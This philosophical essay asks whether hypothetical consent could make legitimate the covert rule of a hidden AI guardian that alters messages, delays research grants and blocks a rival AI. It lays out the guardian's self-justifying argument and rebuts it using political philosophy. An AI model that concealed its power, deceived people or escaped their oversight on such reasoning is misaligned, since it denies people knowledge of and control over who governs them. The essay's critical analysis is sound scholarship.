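# Hypothetical consent as a justification for rule by a hidden AI guardian

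## The claim that a hidden ruler would have our consent

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve futures that might follow from the development of advanced AI, including one he calls the "Protector God". *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Ariel Conn's 2017 summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes its ruler as an AI with almost unlimited knowledge and power that tries to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that let people still feel in control of their destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. An AI also rules in another of the futures, the "Benevolent Dictator", but everybody knows about it and most people approve.

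People under the Benevolent Dictator may be unable to remove it, but they can say what they think of it. If a ruler is completely hidden, nobody has an opinion of it because nobody knows it exists. Such a ruler could not cite an election, a treaty or a signature to justify its rule, but it could claim that people would agree to it if they knew. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent and have long disagreed about whether it can give a ruler any rights. Bioethicists have a similar dispute about patients who cannot be asked for consent.

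Suppose that an AI guardian far more capable than any human protects and steers the world's 8 billion people while concealing its existence. It has stopped two engineered pandemics by delaying some research grants, altering some messages and blocking a rival AI. The researchers blamed the funding agency for the delays, and the people who received altered messages believed they were reading what their colleagues wrote. Suppose also that the guardian means well and that both pandemics would have happened without it. These assumptions favor the guardian, but they keep doubts about its competence from settling too early whether people would consent to its rule.

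### The argument in steps

The guardian's case for itself runs as follows.

1. If people had the relevant information about the guardian and its rule, they would consent to it.
2. If informed people would consent to a ruler's power over them, that power is legitimate.
3. Telling people about the guardian would defeat the purpose of its rule.
4. So the guardian's concealed rule is legitimate.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to make the guardian a legitimate ruler. Premise 3 is meant to justify why the guardian relies on what people would say and never asks them. But it also changes what people have to agree to in premise 1. Someone might welcome a powerful protector that announces itself but refuse one that stays hidden and edits her letters. The hypothetical consent therefore has to cover the concealment and the methods as well as the protection.

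The plausibility of premise 3 depends on the guardian's purpose. If the purpose is to stop pandemics, full disclosure would warn the people building biological weapons. But the guardian might do much less damage by admitting that it exists and keeping its methods secret, as police forces do. If the purpose is to preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, as in Tegmark's scenario, even admitting that it exists could destroy that feeling. Premise 3 is then much more plausible, but premise 1 is harder to believe, because people would have to agree to being wrong about who is in charge.

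### Consent that someone gave and consent that someone would give

A person gives express consent in words or by a sign made for that purpose, such as a signature on a hospital form. Tacit consent is also actual consent, but a person gives it by silence, inaction or conduct that counts as agreement in the circumstances. If a committee chair proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, the members who stay silent have agreed. Hypothetical consent is consent that a person never gave but would give under stated conditions, such as being informed or rational. A neighbour who takes in someone's washing when it starts to rain relies on hypothetical consent, because the owner is out and nobody has asked her, but she would obviously say yes.

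Express and tacit consent are events that happen at a particular time, so we can ask whether the person was free and understood what she was agreeing to. Hypothetical consent is a judgement about what someone would do. It can be true of a person who never does anything, which is its whole attraction for a hidden ruler. The comparison with the washing flatters the guardian, because the owner of the washing will find out by evening and can tell her neighbour to leave her things alone in future.

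### Doing good and having a right to rule

In the conclusion, "legitimate" might mean that the guardian's rule does good, that the guardian may exercise power over people, or that people must obey the guardian. Someone could accept any one of these claims and still doubt the others.

In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. Justifying a state means answering the objections to having one at all, by showing that it is morally acceptable and that people have good reason to prefer it to life without a state. Legitimacy concerns the state's rights over particular people. Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm can be efficient, generous and useful, and can treat its willing customers impeccably, without gaining any right to enrol a stranger and bill her. He also doubts that providing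 unsolicited benefits gives the benefactor a right to direct the person who receives them. On the view he takes from John Locke, such a right has to come from the person's own consent, which binds her only if she gave it freely and with adequate information. A state can therefore be legitimate towards one resident and not towards her neighbour.

On this view, the two pandemics are excellent evidence that the guardian's rule does good. They give people a moral reason not to undermine it, and perhaps a reason to help, but they do not show that it had any right to alter anyone's messages. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring such a right from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing better than other people does not make someone their boss. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the point to superintelligent rulers. Rost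 also notes that Robert Dahl, the best-known modern critic of rule by the wise, argued partly from the fact that no group of people had ever shown the necessary competence. A superintelligence might have that competence, but it would still need a right to rule.

The philosophers Simmons calls Kantians reject his separation and use the same arguments to show that a state is justified and that it is legitimate. For John Rawls, the most influential of them, political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse. This view is much more favorable to premise 2 than Simmons's because it does not require actual consent. But Rawls also wanted citizens to have access to the reasons behind political power. Rost doubts that a superintelligence could satisfy that condition even if it ruled openly, since its reasoning may be too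 opaque for anyone to follow. A hidden ruler publishes no constitution and gives no reasons, so it does not even attempt to satisfy the condition.

Being allowed to exercise power is different from being owed obedience. From here on, "legitimacy" means a ruler's moral right to exercise power over particular people, and "authority" means a power to give directives that others have a duty to obey. Simmons uses "legitimacy" to cover both, along with an exclusive right to impose such duties. Other theorists use the word for something far weaker, a bare liberty to use force that puts no obligation on anyone else. Simmons's *Political Obligation and Authority* more clearly separates the right to make and enforce law from the right to be obeyed, which the dominant philosophical view adds to it.

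A ruler who issues no visible directives mainly needs legitimacy. People cannot knowingly defy an order they never received, so a duty to obey would be of little use to the guardian. It needs permission to delay the grant and change the message. However, an altered message may contain an instruction, and an employee who follows it thinks she is obeying her manager, so the guardian is relying on the manager's authority. The rival AI is a bigger difficulty. If the guardian had only a bare liberty to protect the world, its rival might have the same liberty. To have a right to exclude every competitor, the guardian needs something like the exclusive claim in Simmons's full definition, which he thinks good conduct cannot earn.

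The guardian could instead defend its acts individually. Simmons allows that a particular act can be justified even when the agent has no right to rule, because anyone would be justified in doing it. His example is that even the Nazi government was justified in prohibiting rape and punishing rapists. Stopping an engineered pandemic by delaying a grant looks like a good candidate for the same defence. But this defence justifies only individual acts, not a standing power to watch over 8 billion people and decide when to intervene next. It also makes no use of consent, so a guardian that settles for it has given up the argument from hypothetical consent.

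### A secret that nobody knows is there

Governments also keep secrets, and many people think they are sometimes entitled to. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) applies to the state a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced for private disputes. A secret is shallow when people know it exists but not what it is, and deep when they don't know it exists. An employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her can ask questions, complain or guess what was said, but she can do none of this if she never learns of the meeting.

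Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. The guardian's secret is about as deep as a secret can be. A few officials know even a very deep state secret, and one of them may rebel and leak it, as the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm did when he told the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's surveillance programme. No human knows the guardian's secret, so none can leak it. The secret of Tegmark's Protector God is a little shallower, since people there have at least heard of the AI, though they doubt it exists.

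A secret is shallow only if what people already know gives them meaningful notice of the particular thing being hidden. Knowing that software filters messages and that funding decisions are opaque does not give people notice of a world ruler, so the guardian could not use that knowledge to argue that its secret is shallow. Pozen discusses a similar argument. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside it could have anticipated an atomic bomb.

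Pozen is fairly sympathetic to hypothetical consent as a justification for ordinary state secrets. In his view, an official who has legal power to act and good reason to think the public would approve may act without asking. He thinks this reasoning fails for deep secrets, partly because the official has no solid basis for believing the public would approve. Properly testing that belief would mean telling enough people to make the secret shallower. The guardian might reply that it predicts people well enough not to need a test. That may be true, but nobody except the guardian could check the prediction.

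Premise 3 raises another problem. Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not bear publicity. In giving its excuse for not asking, the guardian nearly admits that it fails this test. Pozen sees the same problem with deep secrets kept by states generally, since the practical reason for keeping them, that disclosure would defeat their purpose, is what makes them wrong for a Kantian. The test is surely too strict to apply to every secret, and Pozen himself mentions the surprise birthday party. His example of a public health agency that keeps quiet about a new virus to avoid a panic is closer to the guardian's case. The agency may be right about the panic, but it has also decided, alone, that preventing one matters more than letting people take their own precautions, and knowing about viruses gives it no special skill in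 weighing the two. The best defence Pozen can find for deep secrecy in a democracy is that it may occasionally be the lesser evil, which is an argument from results, not from consent.

Deep secrets also distort how people understand their own lives. Pozen observes that people see only chance where there is a plan, or they give the wrong explanation. A researcher whose grant never arrives may conclude that her work is poor and leave the field. This also matters for premise 1, because the guardian that says she would consent to its rule has influenced what she reads, believes and wants. Simmons rejects theories that base legitimacy on subjects' feelings of loyalty for a related reason, which is that they would let a state make itself more legitimate by indoctrination.

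### The questions to settle

Anyone judging the guardian's claim has to answer these questions in order, because actual consent would make most of the later ones unnecessary.

1. Has anyone actually consented, expressly or tacitly?
2. If not, can consent that people would have given do the same work, or was the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin right that an imagined contract binds no one?
3. If it cannot, could a duty to consent, or the good results of the guardian's rule, take its place?
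4. Whose consent is the guardian imagining, under what conditions, and how could it find out the answer?
5. Would people really agree, including to not being told?
6. Do research and medicine, which sometimes go ahead without informed consent, offer a precedent that fits?
7. Could approval after the fact, or permission given in advance to a protector nobody has named, fill the gap?
8. Even if people would consent, does a kind ruler whom they cannot challenge still dominate them?

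## Whether people can consent tacitly to a ruler they have never heard of

Nobody can expressly consent to a ruler she doesn't know exists, so anyone who has actually consented to the guardian's rule must have done so tacitly. Defenders of ordinary governments have long had to argue that millions of residents consented without noticing, and the guardian could try to use their arguments.

### Locke's residents and travellers

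The best known of these arguments comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Because Locke required each person's own consent, he denied that a father can promise away his son's liberty, so the founders' agreement to form a state does not bind later generations. Yet he thought that everyone living under a government had to obey its laws, as did foreigners passing through. He therefore had to explain how this duty could arise when most people never promise their government anything.

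In section 119 of the Second Treatise, Locke treats any enjoyment of a government's territory as tacit consent to its laws. Owning land there is enough, and so is taking a lodging for a week or travelling freely on the highway. In effect, he says, tacit consent extends to "the very being of any one within the territories of that government".

If being within a ruler's territory counts as tacit consent, as Locke held, then all 8 billion people would count as consenting to the guardian, because its power reaches everywhere. Locke also did not think that people had to notice their consent. He remarks that because they come of age one at a time, they overlook the consent each of them gives and conclude that it never happened.

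But Locke also limited what tacit consent can do. The obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment that creates it, so a landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and join another commonwealth, or start one in some unclaimed part of the world. A foreigner who lives quietly in a country all his life must obey its laws while he is there, but only an express promise would make him a member. Under a ruler of the whole planet, people would have nowhere else to go, so only death could end the consent that Locke's test would attribute to them.

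### Hume's replies

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that people can give implied consent only where a person "imagines that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government usually think they owe it allegiance by birth, much as they owe duties to their parents. Hume thought it absurd to infer a choice that they would deny having made. He also found it strange that everyone was supposed to have given this consent as an adult when hardly anyone remembered doing so.

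Hume holds that people consent tacitly to a ruler only if they think they have a choice. His subjects believed that their prince's rule did not depend on them, whereas the guardian's subjects have no belief about its rule at all. Unlike Hume's subjects, they have never denied having a choice, but this doesn't help the guardian, because people who have never considered the matter don't think they have a choice either.

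Hume's other reply is that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not free to leave his country. We might as well say that a man freely accepts a captain's rule by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left. Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a course handout, prints this next to a passage from Hume's earlier *Treatise* that is awkward for the argument. There Hume says that a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee has to pay it, although the case is not so different from promising money to a robber. So a terrible alternative does not always cancel consent. The guardian might compare itself to the surgeon, since it did not create the pandemics, but the wounded man knows he is dealing with a surgeon, while the guardian's subjects don't know that it rules them.

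### Silence at a board meeting

Hume's replies leave open when silence does count as consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, answers with the example of a company board whose members stay silent when the chairman proposes rescheduling a meeting. Their silence gives him a right to reschedule that he doesn't normally have, and it obliges them to attend. Simmons thinks silence can have this effect only if five conditions hold.

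| Condition | The board | The guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this. | Everyone hears the proposal. | Nobody hears of any proposal. |
| 2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and people know how to object. | The chairman asks and waits. | There is no such period and no known way to object. |
| 3. People can tell when the time for objecting is over. | The meeting moves on or closes. | The time for objecting never began. |
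| 4. Objecting is reasonably easy. | A member only has to speak. | Nobody knows whom to address. |
| 5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the objector. | At worst, the chairman is annoyed. | This depends on what the guardian would do. |

The first three conditions rule out cases where people are silent because they misunderstood what was going on. The guardian fails all three, since its subjects are silent because they don't know it exists, not because they agree to its rule. To illustrate the fourth, Simmons imagines a board whose members, by tradition, can dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring. Even a clumsy member of that board is better placed than the guardian's subjects, because she knows what she would have to do to dissent.

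The guardian has much of a defence only on the fifth condition, since it punishes nobody for objecting. But if objections had any effect, they would presumably make the guardian stand down, and both pandemics would then have happened. Simmons would not accept silence as consent where objectors faced dismissal and prison, and a pandemic is worse. The surgeon's case suggests, in reply, that a danger the guardian did not create need not invalidate consent to its protection. I would rest the argument against the guardian on the other four conditions, which are enough without this one.

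Simmons thinks that living somewhere could, in principle, amount to consent. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult who dislikes the city may take his property and go, and that anyone who stays has agreed to obey. An open offer like this would meet the first three conditions, although Simmons doubts that emigration is easy or harmless enough to meet the last two. The guardian could make such an offer only by announcing itself, which premise 3 rules out.

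Some philosophers think that Simmons requires too much awareness. Terence Rajivan Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, changes the example so that one board member is daydreaming when the chairman makes his announcement. She doesn't intend to agree to anything, but her colleagues could reasonably tell her afterwards that she had her chance to object and must now attend. Simmons wants the rules of consent to protect people from becoming bound "unknowingly or against his will". Edward replies that much of this protection can come from another rule, that a person consents only if she is responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer is responsible because she could have listened, but the guardian's subjects are not, because nobody made an announcement.

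### The sign outside the terminal

Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, goes further and offers the strongest recent defence of Locke's idea. He starts by dropping the requirement that people intend to consent. Outside a port terminal in Barbados, he saw a sign saying that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to screening or inspection. He went in to reach the streets of Bridgetown, not to be searched. But he entered freely and knew what entering meant, so he consented. If he had told the officials that he never intended to consent, they could rightly have ignored him.

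Puryear also weakens the requirement that a person know she is consenting. He requires only that she could reasonably be expected to know it. Educated adults understand that they submit to a foreign government's authority when they enter its country, even if they haven't read its laws, and Puryear thinks it is a small step to see that remaining in their own country works the same way. He concludes that people who miss this have no excuse, though most residents may never have thought of staying as consent. The step may be larger than he supposes, since a tourist can expect the police to enforce the local law against her without thinking she has agreed to it.

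Puryear's account of freedom would help the guardian most. He takes from Locke the example of a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. The man is glad to stay, so he stays voluntarily, although he couldn't leave. Residents likewise stay voluntarily if they want to live where they do, even if they have nowhere else to go. Nearly everyone wants to keep living on Earth, so the lack of an exit would not by itself defeat the guardian's claim. This is a decent answer to Hume's ship example, at least for passengers who want to be on board.

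Puryear says that if there had been no sign, and no way for the man to know that entering counted as agreement, he would have had a valid complaint about the search and there would have been no consent. The guardian has made sure that there is no sign. It also can't say that people should have worked it out, because it is far more capable than they are and gives them false explanations, such as a slow funding agency. Their excuse gets stronger as the guardian gets better at hiding. People in Tegmark's Protector God scenario have heard that a ruler may exist, so some of them might be careless in ignoring the possibility. But even someone who took the rumour seriously would have no reason to think that staying on Earth counts as agreeing to its rule.

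Puryear accepts that extreme manipulation can make a contented person's choice involuntary. By this he means brainwashing and other methods that bypass reason and leave people insensitive to relevant considerations. A few altered messages probably don't go that far, since their readers still reason normally, though from false information. If a guardian shaped people's desires to keep them content, their choices would be harder to defend as voluntary.

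Michael Davis, another recent defender of consent by residence, reads Locke as a lawyer might, treating tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has actually consented. This makes sense for a state, because an unwilling resident can say so. Under the guardian, nobody knows there is a presumption to rebut. The presumption is also unreasonable. Silence is evidence of agreement only if people who disagreed would have been more likely to speak up, and people who would hate the guardian are as silent about it as everyone else.

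### Consent to "whatever keeps order"

The guardian might give up the claim that people have consented to it as such. People rarely know all the details of what they agree to. Puryear requires them to know only "at some level of generality" what they are consenting to, and his traveller submits to laws she has never read. Edward mentions that people who sign a contract without reading the small print still consent to what it specifies. So perhaps everyone who lives peacefully under the law has consented to whatever keeps order, and the guardian is part of what keeps order.

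People probably have not agreed to anything so broad. On Puryear's theory, residents consent to the lawful actions of the state they live in, and the guardian is not part of any state. The signer of a contract could also have read the small print. Suppose a tenant signs a lease allowing her landlord to do whatever keeps the building safe. She has agreed to smoke alarms and inspections, and perhaps to a night watchman she never meets. She has not agreed to let a stranger live behind the wall and rewrite her letters, even if he once put out a fire.

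The description also fits too many rulers. Hume imagines a usurper who banishes the lawful prince and then keeps such strict discipline for ten or twelve years that nobody murmurs. Hume thinks it absurd to say that subjects who hate this man have consented to him because they have to live under him. But he keeps order, so by the guardian's argument they have consented. If the rival AI had won and kept the peace, people would have consented to it instead without thinking anything different, so this kind of consent gives the winner no better title to rule than force does.

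The guardian could narrow the description to whatever keeps order well and with good intentions. That would exclude the usurper, but then the quality of the rule would justify it, rather than consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that Locke's own theory ended up here. If mere residence always counts as consent, she argued, people are really obliged to obey because their government is a good one. Simmons thinks she misread Locke, because consent can be necessary without being sufficient. A promise to help with a murder does not bind, but a binding promise to give a friend money binds because somebody made it, not because giving money is good. This reply rescues Locke only if there was an act of consent, and the guardian still has to find one. Someone could knowingly give an unnamed protector open-ended permission in advance, which would be a much better case for the guardian,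 but people do not do that merely by living in an orderly society.

### Benefits nobody knows about

Simmons suspects that Locke confused consent with related things. A person's conduct may show that she would have agreed if asked. That is evidence of hypothetical consent, but Simmons denies that it is a sign of actual consent. Conduct may also create the same obligations that consent would have created. It might be wrong for Locke's traveller to use the highway and enjoy the protection of the law while refusing to obey it. If so, the reason is fairness, and a defender of the guardian may hope that fairness can also bind people who never agreed to anything.

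In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play, which holds that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit from their restraint owe them similar restraint. Robert Nozick objected with a story about a neighbourhood in which 364 other adults run a public address system, each taking a day to play records and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the broadcasts, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick argued that you do not have to give up your day, because people cannot place others under an obligation by thrusting benefits on them.

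In *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), Simmons defends the principle by limiting it to benefits that people accept. A man who angrily refuses to help dig a neighbourhood well, and then takes water from it at night, has accepted the benefit and owes his share. Someone whom a mad doctor kidnaps and injects with a drug that makes her stronger and more intelligent has benefited without accepting anything. Simmons says that to accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly, and for benefits that reach everyone this includes understanding who provides them. By this standard, nobody has accepted the guardian's protection from the two pandemics it prevented, because nobody knows the guardian exists.

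George Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), rejects this knowledge requirement, and his theory offers the best case for the guardian. Public goods such as national defence reach everybody in a territory, whether or not they accept them. Klosko argues that merely receiving such goods can create an obligation if they are worth what recipients have to contribute, are indispensable to an acceptable life, and come from a scheme that distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. Protection from engineered pandemics is about as indispensable as a public good can be. Klosko insists, however, that the obligation comes from receiving the goods, not from hypothetical consent.

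Massimo Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, tests this view with a case much like the guardian's. A virus is spreading, and the government adds an antidote to the water of everyone who pays a special tax. Anna declines to pay, though she believes she will die early without the antidote. The government secretly gives it to her anyway, and hides this policy so that others will keep paying. Renzo thinks Anna clearly has no duty of fairness to pay the tax, even though the antidote saves her life and meets all of Klosko's conditions. She may owe the government some gratitude, but this is separate from a duty of fairness.

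Unlike Anna, who refused the antidote, the guardian's subjects have refused nothing. Klosko could therefore say that we may still presume they want protection from pandemics, and surely nearly all of them do. But Renzo explains Anna's case by pointing out that she is not exploiting the people who contribute, and neither are people who don't know that anyone is contributing. Klosko quotes with approval Richard Arneson's example of a man who believes that national defence falls from heaven like manna. Arneson says that the man still owes his share if his ignorance is negligent or culpable. The guardian deliberately caused its subjects' ignorance, so it cannot fairly blame them for it.

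It is also unclear whom the beneficiaries would owe. Under Hart's principle, they owe the other people who have cooperated, and Simmons adds that a scheme isn't cooperative if nobody is conscious of cooperating. The researchers whose grants the guardian delayed bore a real burden, but they weren't knowingly cooperating. Even if we overlook this, fair play would require beneficiaries only to carry a fair share of the burden, such as a tax or a few months' delay to their research. It is hard to see how such a debt could entitle the guardian to write to someone in her colleague's name, or to keep collecting the debt without ever telling her she owes it.

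## Whether consent that would have been given can bind anyone

Nobody has consented to the guardian, so the case for its rule depends on premise 2, that power is legitimate if informed people would consent to it. Suppose premise 1 is true and everyone on Earth, told all the facts today, would say yes. Many philosophers think even this would not give the guardian a right to rule.

### The card game and the painting

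The best-known version of their objection began as a criticism of Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society in what he calls the original position. They have ordinary tastes, talents and convictions, but must agree on the principles before learning their own tastes, talents and convictions. Rawls argues that they would choose the widest political liberty that everyone can share, and would allow only those inequalities that benefit the worst-off.

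Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), accepts for the sake of argument that people in Rawls's original position would choose his principles, and asks why that should matter to anyone else. An actual contract gives a reason to enforce its terms beyond the reasons people had for signing it. If someone misjudges her own interests and signs a bad contract, her signature still counts strongly in favour of holding her to it. A hypothetical contract, which Dworkin calls "no contract at all", provides no such reason.

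Suppose two people are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks that pointing this out is only a way of saying that the suggestion is obviously fair and that only someone with money at stake would reject it. If the player could show that it was unfair, he would have nothing more to answer. He might also have agreed for a reason unrelated to fairness, such as wanting to play so badly that he would have accepted any condition, and then he can reply that he was lucky nobody asked.

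Dworkin's other example is a painting whose owner doesn't know its value. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he discovers that it is worth far more. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

The card game is closer to the guardian's case than the painting is. The painting's owner would have agreed only because he was ignorant, while the guardian imagines people who know more than they actually do. A researcher whose grant the guardian delayed is like the player with the winning hand. Before she applied, she might have accepted a rule allowing someone to delay dangerous research, since she didn't know whose research it would be. If the guardian relies on what she would have said then, Dworkin's objection applies in full, so the guardian should rely on what she would say today.

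Dworkin allows an exception that the guardian could try to use. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether he would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. If he would, this helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it and condemns the doctor. Dworkin argues that the man's will was inclined towards the decision when the doctor made it, so he loses nothing by not being asked. The patient gets the one transfusion he would have agreed to, but the guardian's subjects lose something even if all of them would have said yes. Given the choice, they would have asked questions and set conditions, and they might have accepted its rule for only five years.

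The objection may not be fair to Rawls. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, says in a footnote that he is not sure it is. Dworkin himself quotes Rawls's explanation that the original position combines conditions that we already accept, or that reflection could persuade us to accept. Dworkin concludes that Rawls did not intend the original position as the foundation of his argument. The guardian can't use this defense, because it claims a right based on what people would say.

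### Whether the reasons make the consent redundant

The card game also suggests that when people would agree to something, their reasons for agreeing may be all that matters. Enoch develops this worry with the unconscious patient, who would agree to a transfusion because she fears death and cares about people and projects she can return to only if she lives. These already look like good reasons to treat her, so it is hard to see what her hypothetical consent adds.

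Enoch calls his version of this the Transitivity Argument. In it, the "Normative Upshot" is whatever hypothetical consent is meant to establish, such as permission to give the transfusion or the legitimacy of a state. The "Underlying Reasons" are whatever would lead the person to consent.

1. The Normative Upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
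3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

If people would accept the guardian because it prevents pandemics, the argument implies that preventing pandemics is what makes its rule legitimate, if anything does. The guardian would then be claiming a right to rule because it rules well, which the appeal to consent was meant to avoid.

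Someone might reject step 2 by saying that hypothetical consent does not depend on any reasons. Enoch finds this implausible. We ask what people would say if they were informed or rational because we expect such people to respond better to the relevant reasons. Rejecting step 3 would be hard to justify without explaining why the "in virtue of" relation is not transitive. A more promising objection is that "in virtue of" may change meaning during the argument. If the patient would consent for a silly reason, that reason would cause her consent without justifying the transfusion. But Enoch thinks we can mostly avoid this problem by focusing on cases where the person would consent for good reasons.

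Even if the argument succeeds, hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. People who ask what Jesus would do may think that he would choose an action because it is right, not that his choice makes it right. A guardian could likewise predict what people would accept to check that its rule is good for them. This would be a sensible precaution, but it would only give the guardian better evidence that it rules well.

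Waldron (1987) observes in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism* that asking what people would accept, rather than what they do accept, shifts our attention from their will to their reasons. Enoch uses this contrast to combine the two objections into a dilemma. If consent matters because it involves a person's will, hypothetical consent is no substitute, since she has not exercised her will. If it matters because it shows that she has good reasons, we can appeal to those reasons without invoking consent. A defender therefore has to show that hypothetical consent can reflect a person's actual will even though she has made no choice.

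### Justifying a rule without binding anyone

Waldron thinks that hypothetical consent has some force, and he argues for this by distinguishing permission from obligation. A patient who agrees to surgery gives the surgeon permission to operate but takes on no duty. Hypothetical consent cannot create duties, because nobody is bound by a promise she merely would have made, but it can sometimes provide permission. A surgeon may be entitled to operate on an unconscious accident victim because the victim would agree, even if he never wakes up to confirm it. This supports the case for the guardian, which mainly needs permission.

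Waldron also gives examples where hypothetical consent is not enough. Nobody may use an unconscious man as a punching bag, or put his face in an advertisement for sleeping pills, even if he would happily have agreed to spar or model. Waldron suggests that this is still wrong, though less wrong than doing the same to someone who would have refused. He does not say exactly how the surgery differs, but one obvious difference is that it is for the patient's benefit and can't wait until he wakes up. Stopping a pandemic can't wait either, but the guardian also claims a standing power, and there is time to ask people about that between emergencies.

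The rest of Waldron's theory gives the guardian much less support. He thinks that liberals want a society to be intelligible to the people who live in it, without relying on a "noble lie", Plato's term for a myth that keeps citizens loyal. He also describes a stricter kind of liberal, for whom only actual consent makes a society free. Even this liberal can prefer a society that people could imagine accepting to one that nobody could accept, because reforming a society until consent is imaginable is a first step towards getting it. A hidden guardian can make consent imaginable, but it rules out actual consent because people can't consent to a ruler they don't know about.

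Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical consent binds nobody but denies that this refutes theories like Rawls's. If you agree to pay someone $25 to weed your garden and then refuse to pay after he does it, he has a right to the money. But if he weeds it without asking and tells you, correctly, that you would have agreed, he has no right to collect. Stark concludes that only actual consent permits people to enforce an agreement. Rawls used hypothetical consent to show which principles are justified. He did not need it to justify enforcement, because he based people's duty to obey on a separate natural duty to support just institutions.

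Stark also thinks that hypothetical consent is essential to this kind of justification. On her reading of Rawls, principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, much as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. The choosers are therefore not redundant, since there is no proof that the principles are just independent of that choice.

In her defence of hypothetical consent, Stark calls principles legitimate when they are justified, but she denies that this gives a state the right to coerce anyone. If informed people would choose the principle that an AI should prevent engineered pandemics, it might be justified, but no particular AI would gain a right to enforce it. A defender of the guardian might answer that it doesn't coerce people, since it makes no threats and gives no open orders. But a gardener who quietly took the $25 from your purse would not have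 threatened you either, and he would have no better right to the money.

### Three patients who need blood

Enoch is more ambitious than Stark, because he wants to show that hypothetical consent can sometimes make it permissible to do something that normally requires actual consent. Whether a hypothetical thing can replace a real one depends on what we wanted the real one for. For example, water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't help someone who is thirsty. So Enoch proposes asking why actual consent matters in a particular case, and then whether hypothetical consent can address the same concern.

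Enoch considers three unconscious patients who will die without a transfusion. One has no objection to it. Another is so frightened of needles that he would refuse if he were awake. The third is a Christian Scientist who would refuse because of her religion. Enoch is confident that doctors may treat the first two. He is less sure about the Christian Scientist, but he thinks giving her the transfusion is at least more morally troubling than giving it to the frightened man.

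The difference between the two cases is surprisingly hard to explain. Both the man and the woman would refuse consent if awake. Asking what they would say if they were perfectly rational doesn't help, since we can suppose that rationality would cure both his fear and her faith. Enoch thinks the difference doesn't depend on how they would feel afterwards either, and would remain even if the Christian Scientist woke up perfectly happy to be alive.

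Enoch thinks the difference is that her refusal goes deeper. The man doesn't identify with his fear and may wish he could get rid of it. The woman wants her religious commitment to guide what she does and regards it as part of who she is. Enoch borrows this way of measuring depth from Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who analysed the self in terms of people's desires about their desires. Giving the woman blood is an assault on her self, but giving it to the man only frustrates a desire he would disown. So hypothetical consent can matter when the imagined conditions reveal someone's deep commitments and filter out desires that are not really their own.

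This also lets Enoch answer the Transitivity Argument by accepting it as far as step 4 and rejecting the move to step 5. Several different physical structures could make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would produce the same effect in an organism, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the first patient might consent because she fears death, trusts doctors blindly, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her in all these cases, the best explanation of the permission is that she would consent, whatever her reason. A doctor also does not have to believe in Christian Science to respect a Christian Scientist's refusal. The patient's religious commitment matters because it is hers, which makes it a fact about her will, so Enoch can avoid both sides of the dilemma.

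His answer works best when we ask what people would say if they were conscious or informed. If we ask what they would say if they were rational, we may already be asking what they have good reason to accept, which would make their consent redundant again. This helps the guardian's case, because its premise 1 is about informed people. One person might accept the guardian because she fears for her children and another because he is tired of politics, and it could rely on the consent of both without judging their reasons. It would lose this advantage if it had to dismiss the people who refused as irrational.

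Perhaps, though, people's deep commitments matter and their hypothetical consent does not. To separate the two, Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is devout but weak-willed, and who would beg for a blood transfusion if he were awake. His commitments count against the transfusion, even though he would consent to it. Enoch is unsure about this case, but suspects that the patient differs both from a steadfast believer and from someone with no objection to transfusions. If so, both commitments and hypothetical consent matter.

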